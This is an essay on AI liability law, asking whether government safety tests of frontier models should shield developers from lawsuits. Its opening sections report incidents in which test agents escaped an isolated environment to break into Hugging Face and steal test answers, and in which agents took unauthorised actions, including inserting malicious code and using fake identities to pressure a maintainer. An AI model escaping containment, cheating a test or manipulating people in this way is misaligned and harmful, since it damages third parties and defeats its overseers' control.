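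In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. The agent found a software flaw, escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

Fifteen state attorneys general set out these facts in a letter to Altman, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. They drew on press reports and company statements, and cited Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. According to the letter, OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until Hugging Face had detected the break-in and gone to the FBI. The attorneys general said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told it to preserve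 its records and to stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the letter.

By late August, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had also disclosed what the think tank LawAI calls serious containment failures. AISI's incident was a little different, because its agents already had internet access and did not escape the test environment. The incident led AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise involving seven models. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

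Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times. That is about a fifth of the model's runs, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and a configuration error sometimes made the task look impossible to solve by legitimate means. But AISI said the behaviour was worse than it had anticipated. Anthropic had launched the model weeks earlier, so what testers had learned before the launch had not led AISI to expect behaviour this bad.

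The European Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that OpenAI was already supplying GPT-5.6 Sol to some customers that summer, but this would not apply to the unreleased model.

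### Harm that comes before release

A test shortly before release can reveal very little about harm the model has already done. Suppose Selwood runs its own hacking test in January, and the agent escapes and wrecks a hospital's records. CAISI tests the model in March, and Selwood releases it in April. If the hospital sues, it will ask whether Selwood had properly isolated the agent in January and whether anyone was watching it. The answers depend on Selwood's network and staff, so CAISI could not find them by testing the model at any time.

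An earlier government test might matter more, but it would mainly help the hospital. If CAISI had reported the previous autumn that Selwood's last model could break into a company network, Selwood should have expected its next model to be at least as good at breaking in and paid for stronger containment.

AISI has started work that bears more directly on such a claim. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It has also attacked the systems developers use to monitor their own agents, to test how well those systems resist attack, and built a benchmark of whether agents can escape from isolated environments. A government body could eventually turn this research into a routine inspection of how a company contains its models. At present, a developer can have a testing agreement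 with CAISI without the government checking how it contains its models.

If a statute blocked any claim involving "an evaluated model", Selwood could argue that CAISI's test in March protected it from a lawsuit over what happened in January. The statute would therefore have to specify when protection begins, and should probably exclude harm from a developer's own testing. Legislators would also have to consider harm from tests that the government runs. If a CAISI exercise went wrong as AISI's did and somebody lost money, that person might have to sue the United States, which has only partly given up its immunity from such claims.

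### The shield is meant for catastrophes

People who favour protecting developers can object that the tests should not be judged against today's lawsuits. Nobody is suing over a nerve agent made with a chatbot's help, because no such attack is known to have happened. Illinois's SB 3444 would have applied only to disasters on that scale, so the suicide and medical advice cases could have gone ahead as before. On this view, it does not matter that CAISI's tests leave out self-harm, since nobody is asking for them to block self-harm claims.

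This is largely right about narrow shields. The mismatch between the harms that the tests cover and the harms that people sue over is a strong argument against a broad shield, such as the unspecified "liability protections" that OpenAI requested in March 2025. It is a much weaker argument against a shield limited to the hazards that the government tests for.

SB 3444, however, also covered crimes that a model commits more or less by itself, which are not among the risks that CAISI concentrates on. AISI tests for that kind of behaviour, but the bill required an agreement with a US federal agency, so one with AISI would not have satisfied it.

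Suppose the agent in the July break-in had reached a hospital network instead of Hugging Face and destroyed $1 billion of property without anyone directing it. Under the bill, a developer with a qualifying federal agreement could probably have defeated the hospitals' claim unless the hospitals proved at least recklessness. Their best evidence would have been about how the developer isolated and monitored its agent, which the federal agency would not have had to examine.

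## Should a government test set only a minimum standard of care?

On the present evidence, a government test should set only a minimum standard of care. American courts already treat most safety rules this way. A company that breaks one is usually at fault, but it may have been careless even if it followed the rule. Courts should give CAISI's tests no more weight than those rules, and arguably less, because the tests do not specify what precautions a developer should take. The best argument for giving them more weight comes from economists who study drug safety, but it depends on a regulator deciding how safe the product has to be.

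### The ordinary rule on compliance

In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a railway argued that it could not have been negligent at a crossing because it had taken the precautions that a safety statute required. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that no legislature could work out in advance how much care every crossing would need, so the jury had to look at the particular crossing and accident.

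Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, traces the rule from that case through the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made law, which courts often adopt. Under section 288C of the 1965 Restatement, a company that obeyed a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. Under section 4(b) of the 1998 volume on products, compliance is relevant but not conclusive in deciding whether a product was defective. Section 16 of the 2010 volume on physical and emotional harm repeats the rule for negligence and adds that nobody is negligent for leaving out a precaution that the law forbids. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, still describes this as the general US rule.

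A few states give compliance even less weight. In December 2023 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Mundy, ruled that evidence of a product's compliance with industry and government safety standards is inadmissible in strict product liability trials. Most courts admit such evidence, as Wittlin explains in *Evidence of Compliance*. But if Selwood, the imaginary developer in the hospital case, faced a strict liability claim in Pennsylvania, the jury might not learn that CAISI had tested its model.

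In most states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se. Companies complain that this is lopsided, because obeying the statute does not count as proof of care. Geistfeld argues that courts respect the regulator's judgement in both situations, but that most regulators have judged only part of the risk.

Suppose a regulator is concerned only with hacking. It considers making developers check their users' identities, which would cost Selwood $5 million and prevent $3 million of expected losses from hacking, and decides that the checks are not worth the money. But the checks would also prevent $4 million of expected losses from fraud, which the regulator did not consider. If B is the cost of the checks, and PL₁ and PL₂ are the expected losses they would prevent from hacking and fraud, then

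PL₁ < B < PL₁ + PL₂,

or $3 million < $5 million < $7 million. A court can accept everything the regulator decided about hacking and still find that Selwood should have checked its users.

Geistfeld accepts that this reasoning can also favour companies. If the regulator had considered all the relevant risks and rejected identity checks as too expensive, he thinks a court should defer to that decision and dismiss the claim. The company would have to prove that the regulator had done this, because courts presume that a safety rule is only a minimum. Under the slightly more cautious approach of the 1998 Restatement, a court may treat compliance as conclusive if the rule is recent, covers the exact issue in the case, and came from a thorough and expert process.

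Selwood could not meet those conditions, because CAISI did not adopt a rule about Selwood's safeguards or reject any precaution as too expensive. Geistfeld defends the presumption even for the FDA, which regulates about a quarter of what American consumers spend. An FDA subcommittee concluded in 2007 that the agency had "serious scientific deficiencies". If courts can reasonably doubt that the FDA has considered everything, they have much more reason to doubt that a body as small as CAISI has.

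### The tugboats without radios

A developer might argue that it took the same tests as its competitors, or that few of them took any. Courts can reject that kind of argument under *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which Judge Learned Hand wrote for a federal appeals court in New York that an industry's common practice doesn't settle what reasonable care requires.

In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and a gale then sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows had sheltered at the breakwater, most of them after their masters heard that morning's forecast. The evening forecast was worse. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard neither forecast because the radios they had bought themselves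 did not work.

The tugs' owner pointed out that the industry had not generally adopted radios. Only one company supplied them to its tugs. Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable but cannot be the test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection for the barges, so the tugs should have had one that worked. He added, more narrowly, that there was no custom to follow because some tugs had radios and others did not, and that the owners who thought radios necessary were right.

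The law did require some vessels to carry a radio transmitter. Hand said this was irrelevant to the case, because a transmitter is for calling for help and the tugs had needed a receiver to hear the forecast. Similarly, Selwood could not answer a claim about a chatbot's medical advice by showing it had complied with a rule about hacking.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, use the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have potential legal force in the United States. On their account, a court could, without any new law, treat a standard such as NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, and that evidence could count for or against a developer. They also support some protection for developers, recommending certification linked to caps on liability.

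### Why passing should not be enough

The developer nearly always knows more about its model than the tester does. CAISI has Selwood's model for a few weeks, whereas Selwood has results from months of its own testing and can see how customers use the model after launch. Suppose one of Selwood's engineers discovers a second way past the safeguards a week after CAISI finishes. If passing the test already protects Selwood from lawsuits, her managers have no legal reason to spend money on a repair. They do have one if the test sets only a minimum standard, because the hospitals could still sue and their lawyers might obtain her email about the problem.

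Fear of such emails can also make companies reluctant to look for problems or write them down. Negligence law limits this drawback of liability because courts consider what a developer should have known as well as what it did know, so a company that stopped looking would have to explain why to a jury.

Some dangers also appear only after release, as side effects often do with drugs. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that lawsuits help uncover this evidence because injured people look for what the company knew. She considers lawsuits especially useful while regulators are still working out what to require. Her example is fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. Its risks to groundwater and health were so uncertain at the start that nobody could have written ideal rules for it.

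Sharkey would let a claim go ahead if it raised a risk that the regulator had not weighed, according to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*. Almost every claim against an AI developer would meet that condition today, because neither CAISI nor any other federal body weighs a model's risks against its benefits. She overstates how much the public learns from lawsuits, since many cases settle and the parties often agree to keep documents secret. But the public usually learns even less when a judge dismisses a claim at the outset.

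Safety standards also go out of date. Geistfeld lists three changes that can make even a thorough regulator's decision a poor guide: somebody invents a new precaution, an old one becomes cheaper, or a new danger comes to light. Suppose Selwood would need $20 million of staff time to review suspicious accounts in January, but by June an AI system can do the same work for $2 million. A regulator who thought the reviews too expensive in January may have been right, but Selwood should still reconsider in June. Such changes usually take years with drugs and cars but can take months with AI, as AISI's cyber tests showed.

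### Skipping, failing, ignoring and passing the test

If the test sets only a minimum standard, Selwood's conduct before and after the test can matter as much as the result. Four versions of the hospital case show how.

Suppose first that CAISI offered to test the model and Selwood declined. Declining would not be negligence per se, because no statute requires Selwood to take the test. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), negligence per se requires violating a statute meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victims.

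But the hospitals could still use the refusal as evidence of negligence. Kritchevsky (2018) explains in *What Does Law Have to Do With It* that the law of custom covers private safety standards and the recommendations of government agencies. A company that departs from them is not automatically negligent, but the jury can count the departure against it. The hospitals would point out that five leading developers have signed agreements with CAISI and argue, as in the tugboat case, that Selwood was too lax.

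Selwood could reasonably reply that it had hired outside testers who did more thorough work than CAISI would have done, that CAISI was too busy to test the model before launch, or that Selwood is a small company that nobody would expect to take part. A jury would be right to hold a refusal against a leading developer that had no good substitute for CAISI's testing, but it shouldn't hold the lack of an agreement against every developer.

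The hospitals would then have to prove that the test would have made a difference. In the tugboat case this was fairly easy, because the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. In the hospital case, CAISI found one style of prompt that got past the safeguards, but the criminal used a different method. If Selwood had skipped the test, the hospitals could not win just by showing that CAISI would have found that style of prompt. They would do better to argue that Selwood would have learned from the test how capable its model was, and that a reasonable developer with that knowledge would have delayed the launch or watched its users more closely. Selwood could reply that its own tests had already shown this, but it would then be admitting that it knew of the danger.

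If Congress made the test compulsory, skipping it would be negligence per se in most states, provided the statute was meant to prevent attacks like this one. Under section 15 of the same Restatement, a developer would have an excuse if it had taken reasonable care to comply, for example by applying on time to an agency that had no staff available. The hospitals would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack.

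In the second version, Selwood takes the test and fails. CAISI has no official pass mark, so "failing" here means the testers found a dangerous ability and safeguards too weak to contain it. The result would make it very hard for Selwood to claim the attack was unforeseeable. It would not prove negligence by itself, because releasing a capable model with strong safeguards may be reasonable, so the jury would also consider what Selwood did after the test.

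The third version is the worst for Selwood. If CAISI recommended a $3 million improvement and Selwood ignored it without a good reason, the hospitals would have a dated document showing that the company knew about both the danger and an affordable precaution. They might be able to prove recklessness, for which many states allow punitive damages on top of compensation. But testers can be wrong, and a developer that investigated the advice, found that the proposed filter would block legitimate security work, and chose another safeguard might well have acted reasonably.

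In the original case, Selwood partly followed the advice. It blocked the style of prompt that CAISI had found but apparently did not look for similar ones. Whether that was careless depends on how much a wider search would have cost and how likely it was to find the criminal's method.

In the last version, the testers find nothing worrying. This already helps Selwood under ordinary law, because a clean result from a good test can make it reasonable to skip a further precaution. In some cases a judge could end the lawsuit without a trial. A comment to section 288C allows this for compliance with a statute or regulation when nothing about the situation called for extra care, and a judge could apply the same reasoning to a test.

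A developer can lose that credit because of later events. Suppose a security researcher emailed Selwood a working method of bypassing the safeguards three weeks before the attack, and nobody at the company read the message. The clean test result would excuse that failure only if the law made it a conclusive defence and included no exception for such cases.

### Combining liability with required precautions

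Governments can keep lawsuits and also regulate. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

For frontier AI, these factors conflict. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts have to act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check every developer. But regulation may still be needed because a disaster could cause more damage than any developer could pay for, and victims may be unable to trace harm to a particular model.

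Shavell had already put the first three factors into a mathematical model, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as the company spends more, and an accident would cause harm h. Society does best if the company chooses x to make the total cost of care and expected harm,

x + p(x) × h,

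as small as possible. But a company that worries only about lawsuits will try to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is everything the company owns. The last term means that it pays either the harm or all its assets, whichever is less. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two formulas are the same and liability works perfectly. Otherwise the company spends too little on care.

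In the model, regulators cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so they have to set one standard based on the average. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

It is usually best to combine regulation with liability, so that the regulator sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies do more. In Shavell's numerical example, companies might cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. A regulator acting alone should make each of them spend $86.12 on care. If each company has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the regulator should lower the minimum to $70 and leave the rest to liability. If each has only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to add anything, and the minimum should stay at $86.12.

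Shavell noted that this resembled American practice, in which companies that satisfy a regulator can generally still be sued. He thought the match was only approximate, because interest groups also influence legislators.

A larger example shows how a shield would change a developer's choice. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster of a kind that CAISI doesn't test for, and spending $4 million on extra care would cut the chance to 1%. That would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to spend the money.

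| Developer | Expected damages without the care | Expected damages with it | Saving | Spends the $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable and able to pay in full | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Shielded from liability | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Liable but able to pay only $300 million | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million | No |

A shielded developer might still spend the money to protect its reputation or because its staff care about safety, but the law would give it no reason to.

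The table assumes strict liability, as Shavell's model does, so the developer pays for a disaster however careful it was. Negligence law can give a stronger incentive, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts never made mistakes, the developer with $300 million would spend $4 million on care to avoid its entire $6 million of expected damages. One with less than $200 million would still not spend the $4 million. Courts do make mistakes, so the developer's actual incentive probably lies between the one under strict liability and the one under error-free negligence law.

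A developer's incentive to take care weakens in the same way when victims cannot sue. Under strict liability, even the richest developer in the example would save money by skipping the care if there were less than a 40% chance that the victims would trace the disaster to its model and sue.

Liability is not enough by itself, as the example of the developer with $300 million shows. OpenAI or Google could probably pay $1 billion, but a pandemic that began with a model's help could cost trillions. Congress therefore has good reason to require some precautions, especially against the worst disasters. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead have removed negligence claims over the largest harms.

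A voluntary test does not make the developer take any precautions, so it is not regulation in Shavell's sense. If Congress protected the developer from lawsuits in return for such a test, neither a regulator nor the threat of a lawsuit would make the developer spend the $4 million.

The test can still make liability work better. Shavell also considered a regulator that knows about a danger companies underestimate, and assumed that it cannot easily explain it to them. CAISI can draw on classified intelligence, so it may know things that Selwood doesn't, but it can at least tell Selwood what it found. Selwood then has a financial reason to act on the warning if it is liable for the harm.

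### The economic case for a compliance defence

Many economists and lawyers think courts should defer more to expert regulators. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute proposed a stronger compliance defence, as Geistfeld recounts. It argued that too much liability discourages useful activities and that agencies take a wider view than juries, as Justice Scalia later argued in *Riegel*. *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation* (Viscusi, Rowland and colleagues, 1994) concluded that lawsuits are generally inappropriate when a drug maker has complied with federal drug law.

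The economic argument for that conclusion is sound if the regulator's requirements are strict and well enforced. Suppose a drug company would spend $400 million on safety testing out of fear of lawsuits, but the FDA makes it spend $500 million. The lawsuits then produce no additional testing because, in Shavell's terms, the regulator's minimum is already higher than the level of care that liability would produce. But the lawsuits still raise the company's costs, so patients pay higher prices and some may go without the drug.

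This argument can't support a legal shield for developers that take CAISI's tests, because CAISI doesn't require them to spend anything on safety. If Congress removed the threat of lawsuits, no federal minimum would take its place. The case for protection would be much stronger if a regulator set demanding rules for a particular danger and enforced them.

Supporters of a shield also have four practical objections to leaving these questions to juries.

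One problem is hindsight. A jury knows that the disaster happened, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable. Suppose Selwood could have spent $6 million to halve a 1% chance of a $400 million attack. The precaution would have prevented only $2 million of expected loss, so skipping it was reasonable. But after hearing how two patients died, jurors may feel that the chance was closer to 4%. Halving that would have prevented $8 million of expected loss, so they would find Selwood negligent. AI Frontiers adds that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways, before people have agreed on what good practice is.

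If the test sets only a minimum standard, jurors may still judge Selwood with hindsight, but Selwood can show them what experts thought before the attack. A CAISI report from six weeks before launch is some of the best evidence of what was foreseeable, and a developer with a good report should want the jury to see it. Judges can also reject weak claims before trial, as one did when Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Some careful developers will still lose cases they should have won. A shield from lawsuits would prevent that, but it would also protect careless developers whose victims deserved to win.

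Another objection is that liability delays useful products. OpenAI made a version of this argument for SB 3444 when it told Wired that the bill would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses, as Munis reported. The argument has a respectable economic basis. A developer whose model finds security flaws in hospital software earns only a small part of what the hospitals gain, but might have to pay for all the harm if a criminal misuses the model. The developer may then hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Shavell's economic model leaves out this effect because it includes only the cost of care and the harm from accidents.

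Experience with drugs gives the objection limited support. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* concluded that nobody could determine whether the social benefits of drug liability exceed its costs. It also found that almost all the plausible cases of liability raising prices or driving products off the market dated from before 1990. A chapter in the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) argued that exposure to lawsuits matters far less to drug innovation than the medical benefit does, partly because of the FDA's role. AI developers have no such regulator to reassure them or their investors, which limits the comparison. But ordinary liability does not seem to have stopped OpenAI so far. It has continued to release more capable models while defending dozens of lawsuits, though a few billion-dollar verdicts could change that.

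For 27 years, Michigan had the strong version of the drug defence, which made manufacturers of FDA-approved drugs immune from most claims. Troy, in *State-Level Protection for Good-Faith Pharmaceutical Manufacturers*, defended the law by arguing that the FDA should decide whether drugs are safe, rather than judges and juries. Michigan's law is a poor test of how a national shield would affect innovation, because only about 3% of Americans live there. If a drug maker expected $100 million of claims spread evenly across the country, the law would have saved it about $3 million, which is too little to affect the development of a drug sold nationwide. The burden on patients was much more concentrated, since a Michigan resident could lose a claim that someone with the same injury in Ohio could still bring.

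The third objection is that juries contradict one another. One jury might find that Selwood should have read its users' conversations to catch criminals, while another might award those users damages for invasion of privacy. AI Frontiers similarly argues that conflicting state laws would burden small companies most.

That is a good argument for clear national rules on safeguards, which a CAISI test does not provide. Two developers can take the same test and release their models with completely different safeguards. A shield would make the outcomes of lawsuits more uniform without giving developers guidance on building safer models. If Congress did set rules, section 16 would already protect a developer from liability for omitting a precaution that those rules prohibited.

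Finally, if the test sets only a minimum standard, fewer developers might volunteer, because plaintiffs can use a bad report in court. The hospitals could also use Selwood's refusal as evidence, but that would often be weaker than a report describing the danger in detail. So a cautious lawyer might advise Selwood not to take part.

This worry has not kept the leading developers away so far, but it may matter more for smaller companies, or once a test report has helped win a large verdict. Congress could then make the test compulsory for the most capable models, as OpenAI proposed in June 2026, without changing victims' right to sue. No developer could gain an advantage in court by lawfully avoiding the test. But developers might give a compulsory tester only what the law demanded. If CAISI wants deeper access, such as permission to retrain a model or read the company's own test results, it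 may need to offer something in return.

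## What would a test need before it could justify legal protection?

A government test could justify some protection from lawsuits if it measured a model against a public standard for a particular danger, and an expert body had set that standard after deciding how much safety was enough. AISI's and CAISI's tests don't meet these conditions. Two parts of American law suggest what a test would need: a comment in the 1998 Restatement on product liability, and the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects sellers of anti-terrorism products.

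### When compliance can settle a case

Comment e, an official note on section 4 of that Restatement, describes an occasional exception to the rule that compliance doesn't settle a case. If a product met a safety statute or regulation, a judge may decide on that basis that it was not defective, without sending the question to a jury. This may be appropriate if the statute or regulation is recent, if it addresses the specific design or warning issue in the case, and if the judge is confident that the process behind it was "full, fair, and thorough and reflected substantial expertise".

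*Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* recounts that critics of the tort system pressed for rules giving regulatory compliance more weight in product cases, but that the Restatement's drafters declined and largely kept the older approach.

An AI developer would struggle to claim this protection before a judge considered these conditions, because CAISI's tests are neither a statute nor a regulation. The developer would also have to accept that its model is a product, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one. The conditions are still a useful checklist for anyone designing a better test.

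The main strength of AISI's and CAISI's tests is that they are recent. AISI built harder cyber simulations in 2026 as models beat the old ones, whereas some federal product standards are decades old. But AI tests go out of date much faster, and a legal standard based on Zero Energy would already need replacing.

The tests come fairly close to the issue in the hospital case, which is whether Selwood's safeguards were strong enough. CAISI tried to get past those safeguards, but it had no standard for how hard that should be. Similarly, if a car-safety agency measured every car's stopping distance without setting a limit, a judge could learn how a car performed but not whether the agency thought that was good enough.

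Secrecy is the main problem with the process. AISI has the expertise, and CAISI can borrow it from other agencies. But American regulators normally publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment, and then explain their final choice. Hospitals had no chance to comment on the NSA's classified benchmark or on the unpublished August framework. A judge who cannot read a standard can hardly be confident that officials considered it fully and fairly. In November, CAISI invited public comments on its draft guidance for uplift studies, so an open process is possible for at least some methods.

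Under comment e, compliance also deserves little or no weight if someone gave the agency false information or withheld information it needed. No federal law requires Selwood to show CAISI its own test results, so a judge would have to find out what Selwood had withheld before relying on a good report.

Geistfeld argues that negligence per se, the compliance defence and implied preemption all depend on whether a rule rests on a policy decision relevant to the claim. If he is right, more rigorous experiments would not be enough for courts to defer to tests by AISI and CAISI. Someone in government would also have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and neither body has that job.

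### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 2001, makers of products such as bomb detectors feared that a single failure during an attack could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act, part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. A company can apply to the department for two levels of protection, called designation and certification.

For designation, the company submits test results, records of how the product has performed, and details of its insurance. The department then considers several questions:

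- Has the product proved useful and effective, and is it ready to use?
- How large or unpredictable is the seller's possible liability?
- Would the seller probably keep the product off the market without protection?
- How much danger would the public face without the product?
- What do all the feasible scientific studies show about how far it reduces harm?

Designation caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. It also rules out punitive damages and sends claims to federal court.

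To certify a product, the department must also review its design comprehensively and find that the product will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. Courts then presume that the seller has the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court developed for companies that build military equipment to the government's specifications. An injured person can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

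A designation normally lasts five to eight years, and the seller can apply to renew it. Products sold during that time keep their protection afterwards. The designation ends early if the seller changes the product in a way that could make it significantly less safe or effective, unless the department approves the change. The department can also end it if the seller lets its insurance lapse.

Courts have had little chance to interpret the Act. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the venue and the hotel he fired from, argued that its security contractor's certification protected it from the victims' claims. MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million before any court ruled on that argument.

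Selwood could not use the Act in the hospital case because the criminal used Selwood's model to carry out the attack. The Act covers claims over an act of terrorism when someone had deployed the approved product to prevent or respond to it.

If Congress wrote a version for AI, frontier developers would struggle to meet the existing criterion that they would keep their products off the market without protection, because they have been releasing models without it for years. A developer might have a better argument for a specialised model it had held back, such as one that finds security flaws for hospitals.

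The Act has features worth copying. The seller has to supply the evidence, and a federal department has to find a product safe for its intended use before certifying it. CAISI never makes such a finding. The insurance requirement also gives victims a fund to claim against when a product is designated but not certified.

Two other features would suit AI badly. A five-year term is far too long for a frontier model, and only misconduct in dealing with the department can overcome a certified seller's presumption. With such a certificate, Selwood would keep the presumption even if it had left the security researcher's email about a bypass unread, because it had not deceived anyone.

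### Private certifiers and auditors

A government body might be too slow or understaffed to do all this. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies do it instead, under government supervision. The government would authorise several, and developers could choose whether to submit to one. The body would check that the developer met a "heightened standard of care", and the developer would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. Developers could still be sued under consumer protection and civil rights law.

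A lawsuit over the hospital attack is the kind of claim Ball has in mind. The suicide cases fit less well, since the families could argue that nobody misused the chatbot.

Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. A certificate for one version might soon apply to a model that nobody was using, which is a problem for any legal shield tied to a test. But certifying the company could let a generally well-run developer release one dangerous model under protection it had earned for its other work.

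Competition between certifiers is a bigger worry. Ball wants them to compete on cost and technical approach, and his plan includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business. Developers would still have a reason to prefer the least demanding certifier, and a legal shield would make that reason much stronger. Credit-rating agencies faced similar pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the securities the banks were selling.

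California considered this approach in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. The bill would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers and given certified developers an easier defence against claims for injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028 but does not give developers that defence.

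*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough account of what an outside review should involve. Its co-authors include Ball and Gabriel Weil, the law professor who attacked Illinois's SB 3444, although not every author endorsed every claim. The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The audits would also cover addiction and self-harm, which CAISI's tests leave out.

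Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend the next level, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Under Comment e, compliance carries little weight if a company has misled the agency. Since auditors can't yet rule that out, any legal protection would have to be removable if the developer was later found to have hidden something.

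They also have an answer to Ball's point about constant updates. Each audit finding would list the assumptions it depended on, and would lapse automatically once an important one stopped being true. A finding about Selwood's safeguards might depend on a particular filter running and on users being unable to retrain the model. The finding would remain in force through small updates but end if the filter were removed.

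Some outside reviewers now have much better access than they did a year ago. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and the company Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

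An embedded assessor could answer questions that CAISI cannot answer by testing a model, such as whether Selwood had isolated its test agents properly or whether anyone had followed up an engineer's report of a second bypass. But embedded assessors have less power than the bank examiners they are compared with. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot turn them away. The assessors have access because developers agreed to it, and they cannot order developers to do anything.

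### What Congress might require

Congress has not enacted any binding test for frontier models, but the proposals have become much more detailed. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in draft in June, included independent verification organisations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call reported that it would also have fined large developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws made it harmful overall.

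Its successor in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closer than any other American AI proposal to meeting the conditions in comment e. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans through ordinary public notice and comment. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary.

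The verifier would decide whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA makes a similar judgement about drugs, but here a private organisation chosen by the developer would make it.

The bill also deals with a gap in the hospital case, where nobody had to check Selwood's repair. A developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding to the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. If the verifier concluded that new information had invalidated a favourable finding, it would have to report that within seven days.

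The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The absence of an order would not amount to approval, because a model could be too dangerous for a reasonable developer to sell even if it did not pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

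But the bill's immunity clause protects only the verifiers. After a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A hospital that lost $400 million could recover nothing from the verifier. Trahan's office left this clause out of its summary.

Some protection for verifiers makes sense, because few organisations would take the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues also favour safe harbours for auditors, but want them to apply only when auditors follow established good practice, and to avoid leaving a gap in liability. The bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and recommended adequate repairs. This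 gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't compensate anyone who is harmed.

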